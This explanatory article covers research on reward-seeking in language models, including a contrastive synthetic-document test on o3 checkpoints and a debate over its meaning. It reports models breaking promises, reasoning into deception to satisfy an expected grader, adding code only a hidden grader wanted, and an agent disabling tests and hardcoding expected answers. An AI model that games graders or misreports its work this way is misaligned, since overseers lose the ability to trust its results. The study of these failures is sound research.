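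The researchers trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as fact. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, which described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behavior. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

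The researchers taught each model that graders and users have opposing preferences, for example that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They taught a second copy of the model the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used comprehensions shows whether the model follows graders or users. Teaching only the graders' preference would make the result hard to interpret, because a model that started using comprehensions might have inferred that users like them too.

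They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The beliefs were about three harmless coding style choices, and the opposing sides were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, which the researchers tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

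On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less consistent on a set of ordinary programming exercises and a set of ethical dilemmas. Behavior changed much less over the run when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish the work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two:

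| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Telling it that graders reward finished tasks therefore changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this, while the opposite belief made it mostly honest. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

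To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The measurement identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favoring the grader.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to pass programming tests by editing the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn more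 from exploiting a grader's flaw than the exploit itself, although the size of the effect differs between models.

The o3 trend has other possible explanations. A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because it reasons for longer. The nearly flat results for conflicts without the grader don't entirely rule this out, because better recall would widen an existing preference for the grader but wouldn't create a gap if the model had no preference between, say, users and a fictional law. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change. But the evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and they had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

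They also cite a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 that bears on the skill gap. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. If the suppression didn't damage other abilities, the model was earning some of its reward by thinking about the grader.

### Pursuing reward or working out what the task is

One critic disputed that a model is misbehaving when it reasons about a grader. The model has to infer from the text of a prompt what its author wants, and the critic argued that for many tasks this naturally includes considering how someone will assess the answer. A student who works out what an exam question is testing is likewise trying to answer it properly. On this view, training may have taught models to read certain prompts as exams, and researchers object only because they intended something else.

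The contrastive test was partly designed to exclude such readings. The prompt stated no grader preference that the model could mistake for an instruction, and the documents explicitly described the grader's preferences as conflicting with those of users or leadership. The coding-style results still allow a fairly innocent interpretation, because some of the documents presented the grader's preference as a sign of good programming, and a model might follow it to write better code. That interpretation is harder to argue for the promise task. In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership condemned broken commitments, described its own plan as deception, and carried it out because it expected the grader to check whether the tests passed. In another example, from the o3 run, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading script checked for it, which no user would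 have wanted.

The critic agreed that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but disputed how widely they do so. He had seen nothing he would call cheating in his everyday work with GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had found that the model cheated often in its tests. The faults he did notice were fixed habits, such as stock phrases that persisted even after a user explained that they were annoying. A model flexibly trying to please someone would have dropped them. He suggested that models pursue reward when a task looks like it will be graded and behave differently when it looks like ordinary work.

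A coauthor of the contrastive test replied that other people regularly see models reward hack in everyday programming. Another commenter thought supervision might explain the difference. He got good results when he checked the work often. But when he left a model alone for hours with several hundred tests, he found that it had disabled 15 of them and written the expected answers into the code for 10 more.

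The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, and they measured it mostly on short programming tasks. A model could seek reward strongly on those tasks and rely on simpler habits in conversation. Their definition also covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. Carlsmith considers the first kind less dangerous, because a model that values only the reward on its current task has no reason to hide its intentions so it can act on them later. Some readers found o3's reasoning reassuring for this reason, but a researcher who had studied it thought it was too convoluted to show which kind of model o3 was.

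### Reward-seeking and the room left for honest improvement

None of the studies discussed here measured whether reward-seeking depends on how much a policy can still improve honestly. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints but didn't report how close each was to the best performance it could reach honestly. The late checkpoint had received more training of every kind, so its greater sensitivity to the grader could come from accumulated practice, better knowledge of how models are trained, longer reasoning or a lack of honest gains. Developers also tend to replace tasks that a model has mastered, so a late checkpoint may have as much room to improve on its current tasks as an early one did.

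Redwood's models don't settle the question either. They show that a model trained to exploit graders can become more reward-seeking, but not whether the model had run out of honest gains when it began. Beigi and colleagues came closest, because they tracked honest performance and knowledge of the grader in the same run. Their model could predict the grader's verdicts well before its honest performance peaked, so it had at least one ingredient of reward-seeking before the plateau. But they didn't test whether the model would follow the grader if its beliefs about the grader changed.
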